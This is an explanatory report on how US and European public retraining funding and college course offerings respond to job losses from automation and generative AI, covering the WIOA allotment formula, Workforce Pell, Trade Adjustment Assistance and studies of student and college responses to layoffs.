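Health care has no national shortage in this estimate, partly because employers increasingly want people with bachelor's degrees for the better-paid jobs. This makes health care a less obvious route to a good wage for someone who can afford only a short course. There could still be a shortage of nursing assistants, whom the analysis excludes because their pay is too low.

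Not all of the 712,000 additional qualifications would lead to well-paid jobs. The Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce assumes that each qualification supplies one available worker, and it counts some openings in lower-paid occupations that use the same qualifications. According to the centre's press release, *To Avoid Projected Shortages, the US Must Produce 712,000 Additional Credentials* (2025), workers with a relevant blue-collar qualification have a 37% chance of getting one of the well-paid jobs. At that rate, 360,800 more qualifications would put about 133,000 people into such jobs. The chance is 73% in science, engineering and computing.

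Almost half of the projected shortage is in office work, management, science and computing, where generative AI could reduce the need for new staff before 2032. The blue-collar shortage may last longer, but filling it would require more than six times as many qualifications as colleges now award in those fields. Some workers will learn these trades on the job instead, so colleges may not need to expand that much.

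### Where have the better programmes been offered?

Sector programmes have a better record than most public retraining, but they would help displaced workers more if they ran nearby. For *Where Are Sectoral Training Programs Offered?*, the American Institutes for Research screened 241 evaluations and kept the 37 that met its standards for measuring effects on employment and pay. The programmes in those 37 evaluations had served 769 counties, about a quarter of the national total, in 36 states and Washington, D.C.

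| Type of county | Counties served by the programmes | All US counties |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan | 42% | 36% |
| Urban, next to a metropolitan area | 20% | 25% |
| Urban, farther away | 14% | 16% |
| Rural or with very small towns | 24% | 20% |

Metropolitan and very rural counties were over-represented, and medium-sized towns were under-represented. Very few of the programmes were in the Southwest or the Rocky Mountains.

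The 37 evaluations do not show that rural workers have good access to sector programmes. AIR warns against generalising from them, since programmes that nobody evaluated may be distributed quite differently. Colorado, for instance, has a long record of sector training that the review did not capture. The map also gives the same weight to a county with 20 training places as to one with 2,000. Most of the programmes began between 2010 and 2014, so even an accurate map of them would be a poor guide to what workers can find today.

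Participants were much worse off than their neighbours. In the studies that reported these figures, 64% were unemployed when they enrolled, and average household income was $14,478, compared with $48,876 in the counties served. The programmes evidently reached people who needed work. But the review does not separate workers who had lost long-held jobs from people who had never had a steady one, so it can't show whether the programmes reached displaced workers.

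### Do high-school courses follow local jobs?

High-school vocational courses show how closely a public training system follows the local economy, although they don't retrain adults. They also influence how many young people enter shrinking occupations. Local jobs matter to these students because many will stay nearby. Education Week (2019) cites an analysis that found the typical American adult lives 18 miles from their mother.

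Carruthers, Dougherty and colleagues (2024), in *Career and Technical Education Alignment Across Five States*, compared the fields in which students took several vocational courses with the jobs in their area. They used school records for final-year students in Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, Tennessee and Washington, up to 2019–20. Where a field's share of local jobs was ten percentage points higher, its share of vocational students was about three points higher, compared with ten if student numbers had followed jobs in exact proportion. Around Detroit, for example, business and administration made up 17.2% of jobs but only 8.7% of vocational students.

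Schools were more likely to offer business and service courses where those jobs were common. They were no more likely to offer technical courses, such as manufacturing, construction and transport, where those jobs were common, perhaps because workshops are expensive to set up. Courses matched local jobs more closely for girls than for boys, but mainly because girls more often chose fields such as health and education, which have jobs almost everywhere.

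The courses changed little when the job market changed. After employment in a field rose by 10%, the number of students specialising in it was about 1% higher two or three years later. This response came entirely from Michigan, and there was no response to changes in jobs that require only a high-school education. Students may not know which jobs are growing, and schools may struggle to hire teachers who could earn more in industry. Schools may also wait to see whether a change will last. Carruthers and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right. Most of the years they studied were also years of economic growth, so their results provide little evidence about how schools respond to mass layoffs.

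An earlier national study by the Fordham Institute also found that students took more courses in fields with more local jobs. They took fewer when those jobs were well paid, according to Job Market Monitor (2019). Under federal law, schools are supposed to align vocational courses with the labour market, but the law does little to define what that means, according to Education Next's *Are Career-Tech Students Preparing for Jobs That Actually Exist?* A school could meet this requirement by training students for local jobs that are plentiful, badly paid and easy to automate.

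### Has anyone compared American courses with automation risk?

*Automation in Kentucky*, from the state's community college system (KCTCS), links the system's courses to occupations and gives each course an automation score. The scores use an index with an average of 100 that draws on Frey and Osborne's research. Construction and manufacturing courses scored highest. House painting scored 136 and carpentry 126, while nursing assistant courses scored 97, computer programming 83 and graphic design 81.

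Generative AI makes this ranking of courses by automation risk look almost entirely in the wrong order, so closing carpentry courses to expand graphic design could have been a mistake. The scores can also mislead because they depend on which occupation each course is matched to. A course for robotics technicians received a high-risk score of 117 because the Kentucky Community and Technical College System (KCTCS) had matched it to telephone line installers. KCTCS warns that the scores are only estimates, since graduates often find jobs in other occupations. It also scored courses for the state as a whole, without comparing the number of training places in different towns.

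The Centers of Excellence (2025), which study the labour market for California's community colleges, estimated that 42% of the 359,000 jobs in the state's Far North were at risk of automation and listed safer occupations that colleges could train people for. The study is useful to local colleges, but it covers only one region, so it can't show whether high-risk regions have more training than others. *Jobs at Risk of Automation in the USA* used national figures to advise community colleges, but noted that the detailed data colleges would need to plan courses were unavailable.

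Community colleges seem to train few people for the jobs most exposed to AI. *Community colleges are already the AI safe harbor* (2026), a commentary in the colleges' trade publication Community College Daily, reports that public two-year colleges had about 6,600 graduates in all highly exposed fields in 2023. By comparison, community colleges awarded about 240,000 qualifications that year in the infrastructure, energy and agriculture fields that the Columbia researchers studied. The 6,600 figure depends on how "highly exposed" is defined, and it is far too small to include general studies graduates, many of whom may end up in exposed office jobs.

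The evidence on higher education as a whole is less encouraging. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) compared course descriptions from more than 1,000 colleges and universities with the wording of patents, and found that what students learn overlaps more with AI than with earlier technologies. This overlap had grown over the past decade, though it does not by itself make a course useless.

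No American study seems to compare vocational provision with automation risk across cities, as Chen and colleagues did. Smaller places were more exposed to older forms of automation, so the workers most at risk from those technologies may have had the least choice of training. Exposure to generative AI tends to be higher in large cities, which have far more providers, but a laid-off office worker there may still have to compete for a place in a course.

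## How is public training money divided between places?

In the United States, the main federal money for retraining displaced workers comes through WIOA. A formula based on unemployment divides most of it among the states and does not take automation risk into account. Other public money is paid out after mass layoffs or goes to the colleges that students choose. The European Union has a fund for workers who lose their jobs for reasons including automation, but it usually pays only after at least 200 people have lost their jobs.

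### Three measures of unemployment

For the programme year that began in July 2026, WIOA has $1.396 billion for dislocated workers, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026). The formula divides $1.095 billion among the 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Another $297 million goes into a National Reserve, mainly for large layoffs and disasters. Employers displaced about 7.4 million workers between 2023 and 2025, or roughly 2.5 million a year. The whole budget comes to about $570 per worker displaced in a year, and it has to pay for job-search help and advisers as well as courses.

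The U.S. Code's *State allotments* sets out the formula:

state's share = ⅓ × (U + E + L)

U is the state's share of all unemployed people in the country, and L is its share of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more. E is its share of "excess" unemployment, the number of unemployed people above 4.5% of the state's labour force. A state with a labour force of one million has an excess of 5,000 if 50,000 people are unemployed, and none if 44,000 are.

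Each of the three terms distributes about $365 million, but the number of people counted in each is very different. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Data Factors for PY 2026 State Formula Allotments* lists 7.2 million unemployed people, 2.8 million of them long-term, and an excess of 333,000. An unemployed person therefore adds about $50 to a state's initial amount, and another $132 if they have been out of work for 15 weeks. Each person above the 4.5% line adds about $1,100 more. Only 13 of the 52 jurisdictions had any excess, and California had 57% of it.

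This makes the formula respond very unevenly to job losses. Suppose automation leaves 10,000 more people unemployed in a state with a labour force of one million. If unemployment rises from 3% to 4%, the first term adds about $0.5 million. If it rises from 4.5% to 5.5%, the first two terms together add around $11 million. The difference makes some sense, because a displaced worker will usually find another job more easily where unemployment is low, but both states have the same number of new people to retrain.

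### Indiana and Massachusetts

A Brookings report by Muro, Maxim and Whiton (January 2019) estimated the share of each state's current work tasks that automation could take over. Indiana had the highest share and Massachusetts one of the lowest. The scores are for older technology, but they show what happens to a state with high predicted risk and low unemployment.

| | Indiana | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
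| Tasks open to automation, 2019 estimate | 48.7% | 42.9% |
| Unemployed people | 134,868 | 181,518 |
| Excess unemployed | 0 | 3,911 |
| Unemployed for 15 weeks or more | 42,200 | 68,100 |
| Amount from the three terms alone | $12.4 million | $22.5 million |
| Actual 2026 allotment | $10.0 million | $17.8 million |
| Allotment per unemployed person | $74 | $98 |

Indiana has 1.86% of the country's unemployed, 0% of its excess unemployed and 1.53% of its long-term unemployed, so its initial share of the money is the average of the three, 1.13%. For Massachusetts, the figures are 2.51%, 1.18% and 2.47%, which average 2.05%. Massachusetts has less automation risk than Indiana but receives more money, both in total and for each unemployed person.

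A high risk of automation does not reduce a state's funding either. An estimated 48.4% of tasks in Kentucky were automatable, almost the same share as in Indiana, but Kentucky's unemployment rate was above 4.5%, and it received about $130 per unemployed person.

This is defensible because automation risk is a forecast, and the forecasts for older technologies did not predict regional job losses well. If Indiana's factories automate and their workers quickly find other jobs, the state has little need for more retraining money. If the workers don't find jobs quickly, unemployment will rise and the formula will give the state more money.

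However, allotments respond late to job losses. The 2026 allotments use unemployment from October 2024 to September 2025, and the money became available in July and October 2026. On the same timetable, a layoff in October 2025 would not affect a state's allotment until July 2027. The formula also leaves out people who stop looking for work, because official statistics no longer count them as unemployed. If older machine operators respond to automation by retiring early or claiming disability benefits, their state can lose jobs without gaining any training money.

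### Last year's share

The actual allotments in the table are smaller than the three terms would give because the law also keeps each state's share between 90% and 130% of its share the previous year. Judging by the changes in the U.S. Department of Labor's *WIOA Dislocated Worker Activities State Allotments*, 36 of the 52 shares were at the lower limit in 2026 and five were at the upper one. Only the other 11 could change freely with unemployment. Keeping the 36 at their minimum took so much of the budget that those 11, including Massachusetts's, were about 79% of what the three terms alone would have given.

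Puerto Rico benefits most. It has less than 1% of the unemployed people but gets 8% of the money, or $88 million. The three terms alone would give it about $19 million. If nothing else changed, cuts of 10% a year would close that gap in about 15 years.

Under WIOA's predecessor, the formula exaggerated changes in unemployment and caused large swings in funding from year to year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of State Formula Grants for Dislocated Worker Activities*. Congress added these limits to reduce the swings, since a state will struggle to keep good teachers and advisers if its budget may halve next year. But the upper limit delays help in a crisis. A state whose share of the country's unemployment suddenly tripled would need five annual increases of 30% before its funding caught up.

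### From the state to the town

Governors decide how to divide the money within each state. They can keep up to 25% for responding quickly to layoffs and up to 15% for statewide projects, so as little as 60% may go to local areas by formula. Each governor writes that formula, but it has to consider six kinds of information:

- claims for unemployment insurance
- concentrations of unemployment
- plant closures and mass layoffs
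- declining industries
- economic hardship among farmers and ranchers
- long-term unemployment

These factors come closer to measuring displacement than the national formula does. A town that loses its main factory can score highly on several of them even if statewide unemployment barely changes. The "declining industries" factor could also reflect some automation, although an industry can automate heavily while its output grows.

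According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Training and Employment Guidance Letter No. 10-25* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics no longer produces national data on plant closures and mass layoffs. Some states keep their own records. A state that doesn't may give this factor a weight of zero if it can show that it has no adequate source. Two similar towns in different states could therefore receive different amounts for their displaced workers simply because one state keeps better records.

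The law requires governors to use these six factors and the most appropriate information available, so it appears to allow other factors. A governor could add a local measure of AI exposure, preferably with a small weight. Each local area is guaranteed at least 90% of its average share over the previous two years. There is no upper limit on a local area's share, so its funding can grow faster than a state's.

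With the governor's approval, a local area can transfer all of its money for displaced workers to WIOA's adult programme, which serves a wider group, or move money the other way. The adult programme has its own national formula, based partly on poverty and on areas where unemployment is at least 6.5%.

### Proposals to change the law

In April 2026, a House committee voted 19 to 14 for a bill to renew and revise WIOA. The bill would let governors set aside another 10% of the main WIOA grants for state use, leaving less for local areas, according to Grigas and Moore in *WIOA reauthorization bill clears markup, reviving old concerns over local flexibility*. Both work for the National Association of Counties, whose members would lose some control. The effect on displaced workers would depend on how each governor used the extra money, which could help one town with heavy job losses or subsidise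 training at growing companies elsewhere.

Evans (2026), in *WIOA Reauthorization is Back, but Partisan Changes Complicate its Path Forward*, describes other changes in the bill. At least half of the money would have to be spent on training, and displaced workers could have training accounts of at least $5,000, about twice the average value of today's vouchers. Visa fees for skilled foreign workers, which already pay for other training, would fund the accounts. Up to ten states could combine their WIOA money into a single grant. Evans judged that the bill lacked the Senate support it needed, and it had no companion bill there in April.

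The Trump administration has proposed merging 11 workforce programmes into one grant to each state and cutting their total funding by $1.23 billion for the 2027 financial year. The subcommittee's version of a House spending bill would instead cut WIOA's main formula grants by 62% but leave the money for dislocated workers largely intact, according to *FY27 House Labor-HHS-Education Subcommittee Proposes Steep Workforce Cuts* from NAWB, which represents local workforce boards. The full committee advanced the bill in June. Nearly all of the cut would fall on the youth and adult programmes, which can help people who have never held a steady job. A graduate who can't find work because of AI may need those programmes more than the one for dislocated workers.

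In October, four Democratic U.S. senators proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, which would reform unemployment insurance and create a "transition wage" for people who are retraining. That would address the loss of income that WIOA vouchers do not cover. The 2026 money was still distributed under the 2014 rules.

### Pell Grants for short courses

Pell Grants are the main federal grants for students from low-income families. Until 2026 they generally did not cover courses shorter than 15 weeks, which excluded much of the training that suits displaced workers with rent to pay. In July 2025 Congress created Workforce Pell Grants, which from July 2026 can pay for courses that last at least eight weeks but less than 15 and include 150 to 599 hours of teaching.

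The grant is proportional to the length of the course. The full-year maximum was $7,395 in 2025–26, so a student on a ten-week, 300-hour course could receive up to a third of that, or $2,465. This is close to the average WIOA voucher.

Pell money goes wherever eligible students enrol in eligible courses, and no formula divides it between states. Funding can therefore increase as soon as more people sign up, without waiting for new unemployment figures, but it cannot reach a town that has no suitable course. Places with many colleges are likely to receive the most, and the 144 American commuting zones without a provider will receive little unless residents travel or study online.

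The quality rules could make this worse in places that are losing jobs. A governor has to approve each course as preparation for a well-paid or in-demand occupation. At least 70% of students have to complete the course, and at least 70% of those who complete it have to find work within about six months. These rules protect students from useless courses, but in a town whose main employer has just closed, a good welding course could fail the employment test because there are few jobs nearby, so a college might avoid offering it.

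### Money that arrives after a layoff

The National Reserve lets the federal government respond to a particular closure. States, local boards and some other bodies can apply for grants after a mass layoff, a plant closure, layoffs across an industry or several smaller losses in one area, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dislocated Worker Activities in the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA)* (2020). Eligibility doesn't depend on the cause of the job losses, so the grants can help workers replaced by software as well as those whose plant ran short of cattle.

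After the Tyson closure in Lexington, a special federal award was worth about $520 for each of the 3,200 workers and did not have to wait for a new year of unemployment data. If all of them stayed unemployed for a full year, they would add about $580,000 to Nebraska's initial amount under the formula, or roughly $180 each. They would not count as excess unemployment because Nebraska's unemployment is too low. Neither $520 nor $180 would pay for a nursing-assistant course and a few months' living costs.

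Event grants work well for a closure that makes the news, but much less well when automation removes a few jobs at a time or leaves posts unfilled, because there may be no layoff to report.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States also had a programme for workers who lost jobs because of imports, called Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 and which lasted 60 years. Workers, unions, employers or job-centre staff could petition on behalf of a group at one firm. If investigators approved the petition, the workers could get free training and income support, and sometimes help with relocation or health insurance. After an expansion in 2009, the income support could last up to two and a half years, which made the programme much more generous than a WIOA voucher.

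Under the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, someone who lost a job to a robot did not qualify unless trade was also responsible. Officials therefore had to decide why each job had disappeared, and politics heavily influenced their decisions. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved none of the first 26 applications in more than six years. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, the programme covered 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, under the Reagan administration. The programme's authorisation lapsed in 2022, and it now serves only workers whose petitions had already been approved.

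The programme reached few workers even when imports from China were growing quickly. Between 2004 and 2006, it covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Leibenluft compares this with an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. That estimate spans a longer period, but the programme covered only about 390,000 workers over the three years.

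*The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared American commuting zones that faced different amounts of competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, and estimated how government payments to residents changed. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, annual payments per resident rose as follows.

| Type of payment | Increase per resident |
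|---|---|
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
| Social Security retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| All payments to individuals | $57.73 |

The increase in disability benefits was about 36 times as large as the increase in Trade Adjustment Assistance. Spending on the trade programme rose steeply in percentage terms, but from a tiny base. Most of the public money that reached the affected places came through programmes unrelated to trade or retraining. The trade programme aimed to get people into new jobs, while disability and retirement benefits can end a person's working life.

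The programme helped places even less than it helped people. After the North American trade agreement of 1993, the government set up a fund for communities that had lost jobs, but the fund took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. Congress created another community programme in 2009 and had repealed it by 2012.

Under a similar programme for automation, it would be harder to prove why workers lost their jobs. Customs records show when imports rise, but the official count of displaced workers doesn't record automation as a cause. Leibenluft suggests that most help for workers displaced by AI should be open to displaced workers in general, partly because it would be perverse to give a highly paid worker replaced by AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason.

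### The European fund

The European Union's nearest equivalent is the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers. When it began in 2007, it covered job losses caused by changes in world trade, and it later added those caused by economic crises. Since 2021 it has covered any major restructuring, and the regulation explicitly includes digitalisation and automation.

A national government can normally apply to the fund if at least 200 people lose their jobs within four months at one company, including its suppliers. It can also combine losses at several companies in the same region over four months, or in the same industry and region over six. There are exceptions for small labour markets. Before 2021 the usual threshold was 500. The fund pays between 60% and 85% of the cost of training, job-search help and other support, and the country pays the rest.

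Few governments have made much use of the fund. From 2007 to 2024 it supported fewer than 200 cases and roughly 170,000 workers, or about 10,000 workers a year across the EU. In 2024 the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. Governments have to prepare an application for each case, and both the European Parliament and the member states have to approve the money. A country with a well-funded employment service may decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

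The lower threshold and wider list of causes make the fund better suited to automation than the American trade programme was. But a company that automates by leaving posts empty still wouldn't trigger it. A company that dismisses 40 people a year for five years wouldn't either, unless other local employers were cutting jobs at the same time. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the fund help workers who face imminent dismissal, so that they could begin training before their jobs end.

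### England's adult skills budgets

Since 2019, the national government has gradually given London and England's other areas with elected mayors control of their share of the adult education budget, which it renamed the Adult Skills Fund in 2024. These areas now control well over half of the fund. It pays mainly for basic skills and for courses up to roughly A-level standard, and this training is often free for people who are unemployed or on low pay.

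Officials based the first regional shares on past spending, giving each new authority a proportion of the national budget similar to the proportion spent on its residents in 2017–18. An area where colleges had run few adult courses therefore started with a small budget, whether its residents had needed few courses or couldn't find any.

In practice, poorer areas often received more money per person. In the early years of devolution, Tees Valley, a former steelmaking area in north-east England, had roughly £30 million a year for about 675,000 people, or £44 each. The West of England, around the prosperous cities of Bristol and Bath, had roughly £15 million for about 950,000 people, or £16 each. The difference probably reflects the rules on free courses, since Tees Valley had more people without qualifications or work. This funding pattern matches past disadvantage reasonably well, but it would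 not adjust if AI replaced office workers in Bristol.

Mayors can move money more easily within their own areas. If a large employer in Tees Valley announced job cuts, the regional authority could pay colleges to start new courses without asking ministers to redesign a national programme. But it would have to take the money from training for other local learners, because its training budget would not rise automatically.

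### A new fund that works through states

RAISE US, a group that aims to help Americans keep working as AI spreads, began in June 2026 with four states, including Connecticut. It has more than $500 million for new forms of education and training and is focusing on partnerships with states, according to the Associated Press' *CT among first states in group trying to preserve jobs amid AI boom* (2026).

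Connecticut would be an unlikely place to start by WIOA's measures. It had no excess unemployment in the 2026 data, and its allotment for dislocated workers fell by almost 10%, to $9.6 million. Unlike the federal formula, partnerships like these can bring training money to a state before AI has raised its unemployment rate. But they need a state government that is willing to take part and has the staff to run new programmes, so states with the weakest training systems may find it hardest to join.

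The $500 million is large for a new group but small compared with the possible need. If RAISE US spread it over five years, that would add $100 million a year, about 7% of what WIOA already provides for dislocated workers.

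## Does training change when local jobs disappear?

After a local employer closes, students can choose different courses, and colleges can add teachers, classes and equipment for other occupations. These two responses are easy to confuse. Suppose a college has 100 welding students and 100 nursing students, and both courses are full. A factory closes, and 40 people who would have studied welding apply for nursing instead. Unless the college expands nursing, it has to turn away 40 applicants while 40 welding places stay empty. If the nursing course had started with 40 empty places, the college could train 40 more nurses without adding teachers, classes or equipment.

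American researchers have found that students respond only modestly to changes in the job market. They have found much less evidence that colleges add capacity.

### More students, but not more teachers

Grosz (2018), in *Do Postsecondary Training Programs Respond to Changes in the Labor Market?*, compared each occupation's share of California's jobs with its share of the certificates and degrees awarded by the state's 113 community colleges between 1993 and 2010, giving longer courses more weight. When an occupation's share of jobs rose by one percentage point, its share of qualifications rose by about half a point. It would have risen by a full point if colleges had kept pace with the change in jobs. The later published article (Grosz, 2022) gives much the same figure.

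A simple comparison could get the cause backwards, because dentists may hire more assistants when colleges train more of them. Grosz therefore predicted California's employment from job growth in the rest of the country, which California's colleges could hardly have caused. Economists call this a shift-share method:

predicted jobs = Σ E(i) × (1 + g(i))

Here E(i) is the number of Californians who did a particular job in industry i in 1980, and g(i) is the growth since then in the same job and industry elsewhere in the United States. Suppose California had 1,000 welders in factories and 1,000 in construction. If the number of welders elsewhere fell by half in factories and rose by 20% in construction, the prediction for California is 500 + 1,200 = 1,700 welders. Grosz then tested whether qualifications followed the predicted changes. The results would be misleading if something else affected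 both national employment and Californian students, such as a national campaign to attract people into nursing.

Grosz repeated the calculation for enrolment, classes and teachers to find out whether students or colleges were responding. The table shows how much an occupation's share of each changed when its share of jobs rose by one percentage point. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Grosz's standard errors.

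| | Change in share (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.64 |
| Enrolment | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.34 |
| Classes offered | 0.03 | −0.42 to 0.47 |
| Teachers | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.10 |

Grosz concluded that student demand explained most of the growth in qualifications. The evidence on teachers supports this well, since the top of the range is only 0.10. The evidence on classes is much weaker, because the range is wide enough that classes could have grown almost as fast as qualifications. The data did not include limits on class size, but Grosz thinks the extra students probably filled empty seats or sat in larger classes. Colleges can add places more easily to an accounting class, which needs only more chairs, than to a welding class, which needs more booths.

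The half-point figure also depends on the period, falling to 0.29 when Grosz counted qualifications over the last five years of each decade instead of the last seven. The response was stronger in counties with high unemployment (0.79) than in those with low unemployment (0.41), which is encouraging for places short of work. But it was weaker at small colleges (0.34) than at large ones (0.53), and a small town may have only a small college. The estimates are too imprecise to be certain of either difference.

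Students did not always move towards the jobs that were growing fastest. Nursing and home health aides accounted for much of the growth in jobs for people with some college education, but the share of qualifications in these fields did not rise to match. Childcare, hairdressing and cosmetology grew from 5% of vocational qualifications in 1993 to more than 10% by 2010.

### Why did courses for shrinking trades survive?

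Training responded least in a broad group of blue-collar occupations that includes manufacturing and construction. When one of these occupations lost a percentage point of total employment, its share of qualifications fell by only about 0.09 points. Blue-collar employment declined over the period, so these estimates imply that the courses shrank more slowly than the jobs.

Grosz did not establish why. One possible reason is that a shrinking trade still needs recruits. If a trade falls from 10,000 workers to 8,000 over ten years while 4,000 people retire, employers have to hire 2,000 replacements. Colleges also have little to gain from closing a workshop they have already paid for, especially if its teachers have permanent posts. Keeping such courses open may therefore be reasonable, but it can leave less money for new ones.

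Cost might also explain the weak response, but Grosz found no sign that expensive courses responded less than cheap ones. That test used one college's spending in a single year and left out the cost of expanding a course, so it doesn't rule out cost as an explanation.

### What school leavers do after a layoff

In *Community College Program Choices in the Wake of Local Job Losses*, Acton (2021) studied sudden local job losses, whereas Grosz measured gradual changes across a whole state. Acton matched records of about 735,000 people who graduated from Michigan's public high schools between 2009 and 2016 with lists of mass layoffs, plant closures and prison closures in their counties.

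The lists did not include the occupations of the people who lost their jobs, so Acton estimated them from the usual mix of jobs in each industry. In an earlier version of the research, Acton (2020) gives the example of Kalamazoo County, where a food manufacturer reported 15 layoffs in 2012–13, a paper manufacturer 77 and a bank 168. Business jobs of the kind that community colleges train people for made up 6.7%, 10.9% and 44.5% of employment in those three industries. The estimated number of business jobs lost is:

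(15 × 0.067) + (77 × 0.109) + (168 × 0.445) ≈ 84

Acton then compared students from the same county who graduated in different years, some just after large layoffs and some not. One extra layoff per 10,000 working-age residents reduced enrolment in related courses by 0.8%. In a county of average size, about 52 layoffs in a field turned one school leaver away from it, so a closure that eliminated 520 jobs in that field would change the plans of about ten students.

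Students responded mainly to layoffs in their last year of high school, just before they had to choose, and hardly at all to earlier ones. Layoffs in the year after graduation made no clear difference. This supports Acton's view that the layoffs caused the change in students' choices, because a long decline in a field's popularity would probably have shown up in the later years too.

The students who avoided a field did not give up on vocational education. They chose other vocational courses, usually ones that led to jobs with similar skills. Acton measured similarity by comparing the levels of 27 skills, such as mathematics, negotiation and repair, that each group of occupations requires:

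distance = √Σ (skill level in field A − skill level in field B)²

Students were more likely to switch from one field to another when the distance between the two was smaller. After layoffs in business occupations, more students chose law enforcement, the closest of the other groups. After layoffs in health care, students moved towards childcare and other social services, the arts, and personal care and cooking.

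Layoffs in the skilled trades, or in science, engineering and computing, had much less effect on what students chose to study. In the earlier version, Acton suggested that these students may have had no similar course to switch to. Science and computing differed from every other group by at least half as much as the two least similar groups differed from each other. The published article omits this explanation, and the estimates for both fields are too imprecise to rule out a larger response. Acton also had no yearly record of what each college taught, so the study can't show what happens when a particular college lacks a suitable alternative.

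The weak response in the skilled trades matters for automation because these trades accounted for about half of the layoffs in occupations that Michigan's community colleges train people for. If machinists' jobs disappear but students keep enrolling in machining, colleges may see no reason to change their courses.

Switching can also be a mistake. In the early 2000s, nursing and other health courses led to large pay rises for Michigan students, while childcare and cookery courses tended to raise pay less. A student who avoided nursing because one local hospital had cut jobs might have given up a better career. Students in rural counties responded more strongly than those in cities, perhaps because closures get more local news coverage in rural areas or because one employer there provides most of the jobs in a field. Acton warns that older adults, including those who have lost their own jobs,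 may choose quite differently.

### Four new students for every robot

In *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023) found that about four more people enrolled in college for each industrial robot that American employers installed. Most of the growth was at local community colleges. Di Giacomo and Lerch isolated robots as the cause of job losses, while neither Grosz nor Acton separated automation from other causes.

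Di Giacomo and Lerch estimated each commuting zone's exposure to robots from national figures for each industry, because no one had counted the robots in each zone. If the car industry installs 10 robots per 1,000 workers nationally, a zone with 20% of its jobs in car manufacturing has an exposure of 2 robots per 1,000 workers, and a zone with 2% has an exposure of 0.2. The full calculation adds up exposure across all industries and removes the part of robot growth that came from rising output.

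A booming industry may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Young people who could easily get those jobs would be less likely to go to college, which would hide some of the robots' effect on enrollment. Di Giacomo and Lerch therefore used robot adoption in the same industries in seven European countries to predict adoption in the United States. Companies on both continents would buy more robots if the technology improved, but a boom confined to American industry would not affect European purchases. The estimate is reliable only if nothing else linked to European robot adoption, such as tougher competition from European firms, was changing American towns.

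*The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets* (Lerch, 2023) shows that the growth in enrollment behind the "four students per robot" figure came mainly from young people who put off full-time work to study. Many had probably never worked in a factory, so the figure does not mean that four displaced workers retrained for each robot. Education accounted for only about 8% of the extra men who left the workforce because of robots.

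Di Giacomo and Lerch attribute the rise in enrolment mainly to a fall in the expected wages students gave up to study. If a school leaver has a 90% chance of a factory job that pays $30,000, a year of full-time study costs $27,000 in expected wages. If robots cut that chance to 60%, the cost falls to $18,000. College also offered some protection from robots. In 1990, more than 10% of workers without a degree had jobs that robots could replace, compared with 3.7% of those with a two-year degree and 1% of those with a bachelor's degree.

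Robots reduced pay for people with two-year degrees about as much as for those with no college education. In the final version of their paper, Di Giacomo and Lerch therefore reject the alternative explanation that robots made college qualifications more valuable. In their London School of Economics summary of an earlier version, they had given a widening pay gap as part of the explanation.

The new students entered specific fields as well as general courses. A larger share of graduates in the exposed areas had studied computing, engineering, business or social science. Studying computing or business protected workers from factory robots better than it now protects them from generative AI.

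These enrolments are consistent with Grosz's finding that colleges added few teachers. Robots raised college enrolment by only about 3% between 1993 and 2007, or about one extra student in a class of 30. A college can absorb that increase without expanding, but it could not absorb several hundred laid-off workers who all wanted to start nursing in the same term.

Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang studied existing workers in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots? Evidence from China*, using a survey that followed the same households over time. They found that workers more exposed to robots were less likely to be employed and earned less. These workers also took part in more technical training, and more of them retired early. Their families put more time and money into their children's education.

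The Chinese result shows that adults sometimes train in response to robots, whereas the American enrolments came mostly from young people. But "technical training" could include learning new skills for the job a worker already had. The Chinese result also does not show whether vocational schools offered more places.

### Why colleges are slow to add places

Colleges often open new courses when they receive a grant. McGuinness (2024), in *Local Labor Market Alignment of Short-Term Certificate Programs*, used national data for 2005 to 2019 to examine health and manufacturing certificates that take 15 months or less. Colleges offered more of these certificates in places with more jobs in the related industry. Within a county, however, the timing of new certificates was not consistently linked to changes in local employment.

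Colleges often launched several certificates at once after receiving public money. Between 2011 and 2014, one federal grant programme paid for 2,000 new or improved courses at half of the country's community colleges. Health employment tended to grow after colleges launched many health certificates, but manufacturing employment tended to fall after they launched many manufacturing ones. Some colleges may have been trying to attract employers or help displaced workers move to another branch of manufacturing. A new certificate doesn't always add places for students, because a college can create one by combining classes it already teaches.

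The way states fund colleges makes it harder to expand expensive subjects. Grosz notes that in all but a few states, community colleges receive roughly the same amount per student whatever the subject, which in California was about $3,500. At that rate, a welding course with 20 students would bring in $70,000 a year. If the teacher, metal and gas cost $60,000, the remaining $10,000 a year would take 30 years to pay for a $300,000 workshop. An accounting course of the same size would also bring in $70,000 but need only a classroom and some computers.

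*Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) found a much stronger response to employers' demand at four-year colleges. When demand for graduates in a subject rose by 10%, the number of degrees in it rose by about 13%. Some evidence suggested that cheaper subjects grew more, and sooner, than expensive ones. But the number of classes changed little even at these colleges. Conzelmann and colleagues think the colleges coped by making classes larger and using more teachers outside the permanent academic track. That would be harder to do in a workshop with a fixed number of machines.

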